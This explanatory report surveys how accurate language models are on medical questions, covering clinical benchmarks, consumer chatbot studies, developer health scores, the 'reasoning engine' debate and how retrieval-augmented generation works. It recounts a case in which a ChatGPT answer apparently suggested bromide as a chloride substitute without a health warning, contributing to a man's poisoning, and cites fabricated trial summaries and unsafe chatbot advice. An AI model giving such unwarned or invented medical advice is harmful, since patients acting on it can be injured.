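A recommendation can be dangerous without containing a false fact. One case describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the reaction severe, but recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. It described the danger correctly but gave bad advice, so the error is more like the faulty inference in the belotrine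 example than an invented dose.

The grading probably makes some models look worse than they are. A program built from Gemini models matched each answer to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to seek help, so the rates do not apply to routine questions. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe the chosen cases and are not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

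### Consumer chatbots on patients' questions

Patients usually ask simpler questions than doctors do. Three recent tests of chatbots on patients' questions give very different results, partly because the tests used different kinds of questions and different generations of models.

Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four models, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). A later study of skin advice, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, gives each model's results. In a second test, published in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). The third test, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately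 transparent and readable patient information*, asked four newer chatbots 11 questions each about a common type of wrist injury.

| Test | Chatbots | Measured error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues, patients' questions | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) of answers "problematic" | 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) "unsafe" |
| Tiller and colleagues, topics prone to misinformation | Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, in February 2025 | 49.6% at least "somewhat problematic" | 19.6% "highly problematic" |
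| Wrist injury, 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Perplexity | 18.2% with an inaccurate or misleading statement | None "potentially harmful" |

The figure of almost half in Tiller and colleagues' test is the easiest to misuse. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers designed their prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, since people do ask leading questions about diets and vaccines, but it does not measure how often ordinary questions get bad answers. The chatbots were also more than a year old when the results came out, and developers had since released several new models.

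The wrist study is the most useful of the three for judging recent models on ordinary questions, but it is small. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four inaccurate answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. That is encouraging, but a chatbot that gave an inaccurate answer one time in five would still have about a 9% chance of answering all 11 questions accurately. Wrist injuries also have little in common with the cases that the previous section identified as most exposed to error, such as rare diseases or doses for people with failing kidneys.

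The differences between the last two columns matter as much as the differences between rows. In Draelos and colleagues' test, far more answers were problematic than unsafe. In the wrist study, eight answers were faulty, but reviewers considered none of them potentially harmful. Treating every measured error as a danger would greatly overestimate the risk.

### The figures that developers publish

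Developers could measure errors on a much larger scale, because they have users' conversations. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported hallucination rates on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. The rates were 15.8% for GPT-4o, 12.9% for o3, 3.6% for the faster version of GPT-5 and 1.6% for the version that reasons before answering. If the grading was sound, the rate fell about eightfold from o3 to GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't describe its current ones.

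For a newer model, the health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores instead of a hallucination rate. After a correction on September 22, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, 36.6 on HealthBench Hard and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. These scores can't be converted into error rates, because an answer can lose points for poor communication or a missing detail, and it can keep all its points despite a false statement that no grading criterion covers.

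Longer answers also have more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its raw score of 68.2 by about 3.5 points. The adjustment reduces the reward for padding but does not measure whether the extra sentences are true.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models, because gains on it have better predicted gains on other tests. But it may be a worse measure of hallucination than the original HealthBench. Farrow and colleagues found that its rubrics could barely distinguish damaged answers from originals. The rubrics averaged about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 for HealthBench.

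The GPT-6 Astra card includes a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test covers all subjects, and OpenAI warns that the test's error rates will be much higher than in normal use because it selected conversations prone to hallucination. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

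The most relevant figure comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that in automated monitoring of real health conversations, the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not give the share itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, for example, or from 1% to 0.29%. OpenAI counts billions of health messages each week, and even at 0.29%, a billion responses would include 2.9 million with a flagged problem. Some flags may be mistaken, and the monitors will miss some errors.

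OpenAI also asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users had in June 2026, higher than the physicians' answers. The comparison is useful because human advice also contains errors. However, OpenAI ran the test on its own model, and overall quality ratings don't show how often the model or the physicians made factual mistakes.

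### The man poisoned by bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented case of observed harm. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission, his paranoia was worsening and he was seeing and hearing things. He tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

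For three months, the man had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after going home.

Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the dangers of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. He said he had read in a ChatGPT answer that bromide could replace chloride.

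The laboratory result and his recovery leave little doubt that bromide poisoned him. The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker, because his doctors had no record of the conversation and could not know what he asked or what reply he got. Judging from the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Their own test makes his account plausible. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

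ChatGPT's answer may not have been a hallucination. The doctors suspected that it referred to another use of chloride, such as cleaning, where the substitution might be reasonable. If so, every sentence could have been true, and the fault would have been omitting a warning or failing to ask a question. A test for false statements alone would then not have detected the fault. The man also made several decisions himself, including the initial one to give up chloride.

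OpenAI did not publicly discuss the details of the case. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, which say people should not use ChatGPT to diagnose or treat a health condition. The case can't show whether a current model would make the same mistake, because the versions the man may have used are now several generations old.

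The case also can't show how common such harm is. The man first told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, and ChatGPT's role came out only after he had recovered enough to describe his experiment. Other patients may never mention a chatbot, and doctors may not ask, so published cases probably undercount the harm. They also leave out the benefits, since a patient who goes to hospital in time because a chatbot recognised a heart attack is unlikely to appear in a case report.

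### How many people use these tools

By OpenAI's own count in June 2026, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That includes people asking about insurance or healthy habits as well as symptoms and drugs, but an error rate too low to detect in a test of a few hundred questions could still affect many people.

Figures for doctors are less certain. Wu and colleagues write that 66% of American physicians use language models, citing an American Medical Association report on changes from 2023 to 2024. The figure is therefore about two years old, and it may include doctors who use other kinds of AI, because the report's title refers to AI in health care generally. Wu and colleagues also mention an estimate from OpenEvidence, which makes a clinical AI tool, that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used such a tool.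 Neither figure measures how often doctors followed an AI recommendation.

A doctor can catch a model's mistake before it reaches a patient, but can also ignore good advice. Wu and colleagues studied this in a randomized trial with 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than those of the leading models working alone, partly because physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 alone. The trial graded written plans for past cases, so it measured potential harm rather than actual harm to patients.

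## What is the argument for using a model as a reasoning engine?

If a program can place a drug's current label in the model's input, the model doesn't need to recall the dose from training. It only has to read the label, apply it to the patient and explain the result. Supporters of the reasoning-engine approach want models to handle medical facts in general this way.

### Where the phrase came from

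In March 2023, around the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told ABC News that the company's models were "a reasoning engine, not a fact database" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023). He conceded that they could also act as a fact database, but said this wasn't what made them special. He hoped the model would become a reasoning engine over time and use the internet to help separate fact from fiction. Until then, he said, people should not rely on it as a primary source of accurate information.

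Later that month, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he suspected too much of the models' processing power was going into using them as databases. He added that the ability to reason had somehow come out of "ingesting human knowledge" (transcribed in Auphonic's *Sam Altman*). If so, it may be hard to get the reasoning without the knowledge.

Dan Shipper, co-founder of the publisher Every, developed the idea in his essay *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine* (2023). It begins with Percival Lowell, an astronomer who saw straight lines on Mars through a weak telescope and reasoned that they were canals built by a struggling civilisation. Shipper argued that reasoning from poor information can produce a confident fabrication. When he asked GPT-4 who he was, it named two companies he had not founded. The same model did much better with web search.

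Shipper's test is a fair example of how a model can recall a rare fact badly when a search would find it easily. But he also claimed that training improves a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. The steep rise in closed-book accuracy on AA-Omniscience is evidence against this claim.

The idea reached a leading medical journal in December 2023, when *Nature Medicine* published a letter by Truhn, Reis-Filho and Kather (2023), *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines, not knowledge databases*. The title refers to scientific reasoning, which is a different use from answering a patient's question about a dose.

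Truhn and Kather have since worked on systems that do more than read supplied text. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (2025), written with Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, describes a system that connects GPT-4 to medical documents, web search and programs that analyse scans and tissue slides. The paper criticises retrieval alone for reducing models to "mere information extraction tools". On 20 simulated cancer cases, the full system covered 87.2% of the points that experts expected in a good answer, against 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 alone lacked the tools to analyse the images, so the gap shows how much a model needs information about the patient and is only weak evidence on whether it should rely on its memory.

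In *Artificial intelligence agents in cancer research and oncology*, Truhn, Azizi and colleagues (2026) describe models as agents, which plan a series of steps and use outside knowledge and software with little or no human input. This version of the idea requires more of the model, because an agent has to decide what information to get as well as what follows from it.

### The four premises

For medical answers, the argument needs four premises:

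1. Models' recall of specific medical facts is unreliable.
2. A search can find the right text.
3. The model will follow that text.
4. The model can reason well without relying on stored facts.

The argument assumes that models recall specific facts unreliably. This premise would be doubtful if a model without sources could give rare and recently revised doses as accurately as a pharmacist with the current labels, and abstained when it could not. Good recall of common facts would not be enough, because the premise concerns specific ones. The closed-book results on AA-Omniscience support the premise so far.

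The argument assumes that a search can find the right text. That assumption would be weaker if searches often returned nothing relevant or an outdated drug label, or if no document answered some of the questions. It is far from safe. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, found relevant text for only 46% of 104 questions, though by a strict standard.

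The argument assumes that a model will answer from the text it is given rather than from memory. To test this, researchers need a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, because if the two agree, the answer would be the same either way. For example, if a model has learned belotrine's old dose of 20 mg and still gives it when shown the new label, the assumption fails.

There is some reason to expect models to use supplied text well. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described what a model retains from training as a "hazy recollection" and compared the text in its input to working memory. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that Llama 3, an open model, has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each token of its training text but uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage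 for each token of its input, about 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why a model may reproduce a label in its input exactly but only approximate one from its training, though more storage doesn't guarantee better use.

Following a text helps only if the text is correct. A model that followed everything in its input would repeat a dangerous dose from a forum post, and a model needs some medical knowledge to detect that a dose looks wrong.

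The argument assumes that a model can reason well from facts in its input without having stored them. This premise would be undermined if a model had every specific fact it needed in its input and still reasoned worse because it had learned less medicine. The model would still need some background knowledge. If belotrine's label said to halve the dose in "severe renal impairment", the model would have to connect those words with an eGFR of 25. Someone could add a definition to the input, but it would use other medical terms, and nobody can define them all.

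Karpathy thinks researchers should try to separate a model's knowledge from its general methods for solving problems. In his view, training gives a model both, and the knowledge may even hold it back by encouraging it to rely on memory. He would remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This is a proposal for research, so it isn't evidence that the separation works.

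### A strong form and a weak form

People who call a model a reasoning engine may be making either of two arguments. The strong one is that a model should never use stored knowledge. The weak one is that stored knowledge should never be the final authority for a fact, such as a dose, a guideline threshold or a trial result, that a reader could look up in a trusted source.

Altman came close to the strong form in June 2025. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that his ideal was a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, an enormous amount of input text and access to every possible tool. It would not matter whether such a model contained the relevant knowledge, and he called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous". In 2023 he had conceded that models can also act as a fact database, which fits the weak form better.

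The difference has practical consequences, which a simple formula can show. If r is the share of questions for which the search finds relevant text, a is the accuracy on those questions, and b is the accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on multiple-choice questions about radiology. On average, the search found relevant text for about 46% of the questions (r). The models answered about 81% of those correctly (a) and about 69% of the others (b), so overall accuracy was 0.46 × 0.81 + 0.54 × 0.69, or about 75%. Half of the correct answers were to questions for which the search had found no relevant text. The models presumably got most of those right from stored knowledge and the rest by guessing.

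Under the strong form, a model would have to decline those questions. Assuming it could recognise them, it would answer about 37% of all the questions correctly and 9% wrongly, and leave 54% unanswered. Without that rule, the models answered about 75% correctly and about 25% wrongly. The calculation probably underestimates the strong form, because the radiologist who graded the text rejected any that contained incorrect or off-topic material, and some of the rejected text may still have helped.

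Which result is better depends on the question. Losing half of the correct answers to avoid nearly two thirds of the errors may be worthwhile when the question is about an opioid dose, but it would not be for someone trying to understand what a scan might mean. The weak form allows for both cases, because the model can decline to give an unsourced dose but still offer a possible explanation of a scan, marked as unconfirmed.

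The weak form also lets a model check retrieved documents against its memory. If a typing error in a document changed belotrine's dose from 10 mg to 100 mg, a model that had learned the usual dose could point out the conflict. It should not silently replace the number, because its memory might be out of date.

### The case for stored knowledge

Five months before the *Nature Medicine* letter, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), which had nearly the opposite emphasis. They tested Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered 67.6% correctly, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. Accuracy roughly doubled from the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, to the largest.

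The team then adapted Flan-PaLM to medicine with a small number of example answers and called the result Med-PaLM. Both models and a group of clinicians answered 140 questions from the public, and other clinicians compared the answers. They judged 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to be in line with the scientific consensus, against 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of the clinicians'. The share that could lead to harm was 29.7% for Flan-PaLM, 5.9% for Med-PaLM and 5.7% for the clinicians.

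A few examples could not have taught the model much medicine, so Flan-PaLM must already have held much of the knowledge that Med-PaLM used. The team also found a partial way to tell when that knowledge was reliable. They had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and withheld its answers to the 45% of questions on which it was least consistent. Accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%.

The results are limited evidence about patients. Only one clinician rated each answer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study presenting Med-PaLM*, the computer scientist James Davenport objected that practising medicine does not consist of answering medical questions. But models have since scored above 90% on licensing-style questions, so the case that they store useful medical knowledge is stronger than it was in 2023.

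This is good evidence against the strong form, since it would be wasteful to forbid a model from using knowledge that is right so often. It counts much less against the weak form, because exams mostly test material that textbooks repeat, which models should recall best, and an average score doesn't show whether a particular dose is right. The two camps have also moved closer together. Shekoofeh Azizi, a joint first author of the Med-PaLM paper, wrote the 2026 review of agents with Truhn and Kather.

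### Three questions

The woman with an eGFR of 25 asks how much belotrine to take. The answer depends on arbitrary numbers stated in one short document, which a program can find by the drug's name. The model then has to do little more than compare her eGFR with a cutoff and halve the dose. Its memory could add little except the old dose. Drug dosing is the best case for using a model as a reasoning engine, and even the strong form of the argument is reasonable here.

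**A summary of conflicting trials.** Suppose a doctor asks whether belotrine keeps people with kidney disease out of hospital. A trial of 4,000 patients found no benefit, but a trial of 600 found a large benefit. The model needs the trial reports, because without them it can invent a summary. *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations* (Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler, 2023) describes a believable but completely fabricated summary of three studies that ChatGPT wrote for another group's paper. ChatGPT had no internet access, and its training data ended in September 2021.

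Retrieval would supply the real results, but the argument is weaker than it was for the dose. Retrieval now has to find every relevant trial, and missing one could reverse the conclusion. Telling the model to follow the evidence doesn't help much when the reports disagree. The model has to judge whether the smaller trial enrolled sicker patients, stopped early or measured something less important. It needs to know how trials go wrong, because the reports may not explain their own weaknesses. A reader can check the numbers in the summary against the reports, but can't as easily check whether the model gave each trial the right weight.

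A man taking ciprofloxacin for an infection develops double vision and trouble swallowing. He may have undiagnosed myasthenia gravis that the antibiotic has made worse. A search for the drug and the disease together would immediately find the warning about this, but only someone who already suspected the connection would run that search. A search for double vision alone would return a long list of causes. No document gives this man's diagnosis, so the model needs stored knowledge to decide what to look up, which patient details matter and what to ask him next.

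In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested how well models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models had to request test results and other details one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an overall score of 68.1%. On average, models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained genetic results needed to choose a treatment. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its final diagnosis was too about two thirds of the time.

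Models that requested more of the available information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), and Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they seek information, not by a lack of medical knowledge. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because better models may both request more useful information and have more medical knowledge. Many final diagnoses also lost marks for giving the right disease without its exact subtype under current classifications, which could happen as easily because the model lacked a medical fact as because it hadn't requested a test.

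For the man with double vision, the strong form would remove the stored knowledge the model needs to suggest myasthenia gravis. The weak form still helps, because once the model has suggested the disease from memory, it can retrieve ciprofloxacin's label to confirm the warning and a guideline to find the right test.

### Advantages that do not depend on accuracy

Retrieval would be useful even if it made answers no more accurate on average, partly because people can update the sources without retraining the model. When belotrine's label changes, a hospital can replace one document and the new dose is available the same day. It can also remove a retracted study or add its own local guideline. In the Science Media Centre responses to Med-PaLM, the computer scientist Anthony Cohn said that keeping up with changing medical practice is a challenging problem for models because training them takes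 so much time and money.

The second reason is that a reader can check the answer. The woman with poor kidney function can open the retrieved label and check her dose against the rule. Cohn pointed out that nobody can directly inspect or verify the knowledge encoded in a model, and that the only way to find its limits is to ask it questions.

That works only if the model cites the right document and the reader opens it. In the cancer system that Ferber and colleagues built, experts judged 194 of 257 references to be correct. Another 59 were irrelevant to the statements they accompanied, and four were wrong. Most assistants now have web search and similar tools, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that these tools do not remove the need to verify the output.

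## How does retrieval bring outside evidence into an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way to give a language model outside evidence, adds retrieved passages to the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network converted every passage into a list of numbers, a second did the same for each question, and a program fetched the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model with 400 million parameters then worked out how probable each answer was with each passage in view. In the simpler of their two versions, the overall probability was a weighted average:

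p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the best-matching passages. Suppose a search gives belotrine's current label a weight of 0.7 and its old label a weight of 0.3. If the model gives "10 mg" a probability of 0.9 when it reads the current label and 0.1 when it reads the old one, the overall probability of "10 mg" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

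Current systems usually put all the passages into a single input and leave the model to combine them. This works with models that weren't trained for retrieval, but it removes the explicit weights, so the model has to infer that one of the two labels is out of date.

Lewis and colleagues designed retrieval to work alongside the model's stored knowledge. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time on one set of questions. In that respect, the original method was closer to the weak form of the reasoning-engine argument than to the strong one.

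### Choosing the documents and cutting them up

Developers first decide which documents the program may search. The system in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) searches articles from Turkish hospital websites. The team removed duplicates and very short articles, which left 22,135. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader collection of research papers, clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks, a medical reference work and all of Wikipedia.

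A broad collection can cover more questions but also contains more text unrelated to medicine. When Kim and colleagues entered the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and one of their two models then described the character.

Next, a program cuts the documents into passages, often called chunks. A whole guideline covers too many subjects to match any single question closely, and most of it would be useless to the model. Jamil and colleagues produced 206,166 chunks of 1,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 150. The overlap means that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk will often appear whole in the next.

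Fixed-length cuts cause particular trouble in tables. If belotrine's label listed its doses in a table, a cut could leave "5 mg twice a day" in one chunk and the column heading "eGFR below 30" in another. The first chunk would contain a dose but not which patients it is for. In *From PDF to Evidence*, Lin and Du (2026) avoid this by making each table row a separate passage with its column headings attached.

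They tested the method with 199 questions about 26 clinical guidelines. For questions that depended on a table, the method returned the right table among its first five results 75% of the time, compared with 51% when the program indexed each part of a page without its headings. The method did worse on questions about ordinary text (44% against 54%) because it merged several paragraphs into one passage. Cutting documents at their headings found the right page about as often, and with less text. The extra work therefore seems worthwhile mainly for tables, where guidelines tend to put doses.

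Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, split textbooks into chunks that stayed within a single section and never broke a sentence. In their early trials, fixed-length chunks had done no better than no retrieval.

### Searching by keyword and by meaning

The program can index the passages in two ways. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The usual scoring formula, BM25, gives a passage more credit the more often it contains the words in the question, but each repetition adds less than the one before. It also penalises long passages, as *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) explains. With one common setting, a word that occurs f times in a passage of average length contributes

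2.5 × f / (f + 1.5)

multiplied by a weight that is higher for rare words. One occurrence gives 1, two give 1.43 and ten give only 2.17, so a passage cannot win just by repeating "belotrine".

Keyword search works well for drug names but poorly when the patient and the document use different words. A search for "water pills" might miss a passage about "diuretics". A vector index deals with this by using a neural network to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a search system for the UK's national NICE guidelines, considered several such networks. One, from OpenAI, produces 3,072 numbers for each text.

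The program converts the question in the same way and compares it with each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the vectors for the question and the passage, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. To get q · p, the program multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

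For example, suppose a question has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and two passages have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three vectors have a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the program would rank the first passage higher.

Vector search is weaker on rare words. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025), a mathematical paper on distances between vectors, notes that vector search struggles with proper names and technical terms that were scarce in the network's training text. The name of a newly approved drug is one such term. Many medical systems therefore run both searches and merge the two lists.

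The two kinds of score are on different scales, so the program can't simply add them. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

fused score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + vector rank)

A passage that comes first in the keyword list and tenth in the vector list scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317, so it ranks higher.

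Merging the two search methods doesn't always help. *When Documents Disagree* (2026), which searched transplant centres' patient handbooks, cites earlier evidence that the combination beats either method alone on biomedical text. But when Lin and Du used their table-row method, vector search alone put the right page in the first five results for 91% of questions, compared with 88% for the combination. The combination did best when they indexed whole pages. Developers probably need to test both vector search alone and the combination on their own documents.

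### Why a similar passage may be the wrong one

A high similarity score means that a passage covers much the same topic as the question, not that it applies to the patient. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposed framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, gives the example of a four-year-old with an ear infection who weighs 17 kg. The right dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin is 80–90 mg per kilogram a day, or about 1,360–1,530 mg a day for this child.

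Suppose an adult who weighs 70 kg asks how much amoxicillin to take for an ear infection. A passage with the children's dose could easily score higher than a general passage about adult doses, because it names the same drug and the same illness. Even with an accurate passage and correct arithmetic, a model that applied the children's dose to this adult's weight would recommend 5,600–6,300 mg a day, far more than doctors normally prescribe to adults for this infection.

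Even opposite statements can have similar vectors. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three embedding networks. The cosine similarities were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96.

Kim and colleagues found similar mismatches in real searches. When GPT-4o answered from memory, it judged a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the patient in the question. In another case, someone asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. The model answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as a standard single dose, although they weren't designed to find the safest dose.

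Labels on the passages can prevent some of these errors. For amoxicillin, the labels could be "adults" and "children". Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, labelled every passage with its guideline and section. Their program fetched 100 passages and kept the five best that had the right labels. But the team already knew which section each question came from, because it had written the questions from those sections. In ordinary use, the user would have to choose the section or the program would have to guess it.

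### Re-ranking the passages and writing the answer

Vector search is fast because the program converts the passages into numbers before anyone asks a question, but it never compares the words of the question directly with those of a passage. A second network, called a cross-encoder, makes this comparison by processing the question and one passage together and scoring the pair. It is therefore more likely to detect, for example, that the question is about an adult and the passage is about a child.

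A cross-encoder has to run again for every pair, which would mean 206,166 runs per question in Jamil and colleagues' collection. Developers therefore use it only to re-rank a shortlist. Sultana and colleagues re-ranked up to 150 candidates and kept six. They limited the total to 1,200 tokens because much longer inputs seemed to make answers less accurate by adding irrelevant text. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* uses three passages, *When Documents Disagree* uses five, and the main experiment by Kim and colleagues uses 16 without re-ranking.

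The program then assembles the model's input from the instructions, the chosen passages and the question. Jamil and colleagues instruct their model to use only the retrieved evidence, to avoid unsupported diagnoses and doses, and to indicate when the evidence is insufficient. These instructions reflect the strong form of the reasoning-engine argument, but the model may not always follow them.

To add citations, the program can number the passages and ask the model to put the matching number after each statement. If the program has kept the title and web address of each passage's source, it can turn the number into a link. But the model generates citation numbers the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so it can attach the wrong one.

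### Measuring what the search found

A wrong answer can result from a bad search or from a model that misused good passages. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues started with a list of "must-have" facts for each question, meaning those that a correct answer has to include. Medical experts then checked which retrieved passages supported which facts. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of them. The team calculated three measures:

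- Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant.
- The miss rate is the share of questions for which the search returns no relevant passage.
- Coverage is the share of must-have facts that at least one retrieved passage supports.

Suppose someone with kidney disease asks how to take belotrine safely. A complete answer needs four facts: the standard dose, the rule about halving it, the potassium test, and a warning (invented for this example) to avoid salt substitutes that contain potassium. The search returns five passages. One gives the standard dose and the halving rule, and another gives the potassium test. The other three cover the drug's chemistry, its price and a different medicine.

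Two of the five passages are relevant, so precision is 0.4. Together they support three of the four facts, so coverage is 0.75. The question doesn't count as a miss, because the search found something relevant. If the search found nothing relevant for one question in ten, the miss rate would be 0.1.

Now suppose the model uses only the passage about doses. Its answer contains two of the four facts, so coverage falls to 0.5. The search missed the warning about salt substitutes, while the model left out the potassium test even though it was in the input. A better search could find the warning but might not make the model include the test.

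Retrieving more passages cannot lower coverage or raise the miss rate, but it often lowers precision. Adding five irrelevant passages would leave coverage at 0.75 and cut precision to 0.2.

These measures can also hide a dangerous passage. Belotrine's old label gives the wrong standard dose but the right rule about kidneys. Because it supports one must-have fact, it would count as relevant and could raise the precision score.

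### Variants of the basic method

Developers have changed the basic method in several ways, mostly to fix a particular failure.

Evidence filtering addresses low precision. A re-ranker puts passages in order, but the program still keeps the top five or six even if all of them are useless. A filter judges each passage separately and can reject every one. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to do this on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that experts had labelled. The model outputs "Yes" if the passage contains evidence that helps answer the question and "No" otherwise, and the program discards every passage marked "No". Filtering can also reduce coverage, for example if the filter wrongly rejects the only passage about the potassium test.

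Query rewriting addresses misses and low coverage caused by the wording of the question. A patient's long story can bury the important symptom, while a very short question may give the search too little to match. Sultana and colleagues have a model turn the question into a search phrase of no more than 12 words. In their example, a case that begins with a 17-year-old who develops itchy welts after eating peanuts becomes "IgE mediated mast cell degranulation superficial dermis urticaria". The program searches with both this phrase and the original question. Kim and colleagues instead have the model reason through the question and then search with that reasoning alone.

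Both versions depend on what the model learned in training. The peanut story doesn't mention IgE or mast cells, so the model had to supply that mechanism itself before the search began. If its first guess is wrong, the search may return good evidence about the wrong disease. Searching with the original question as well gives some protection against this.

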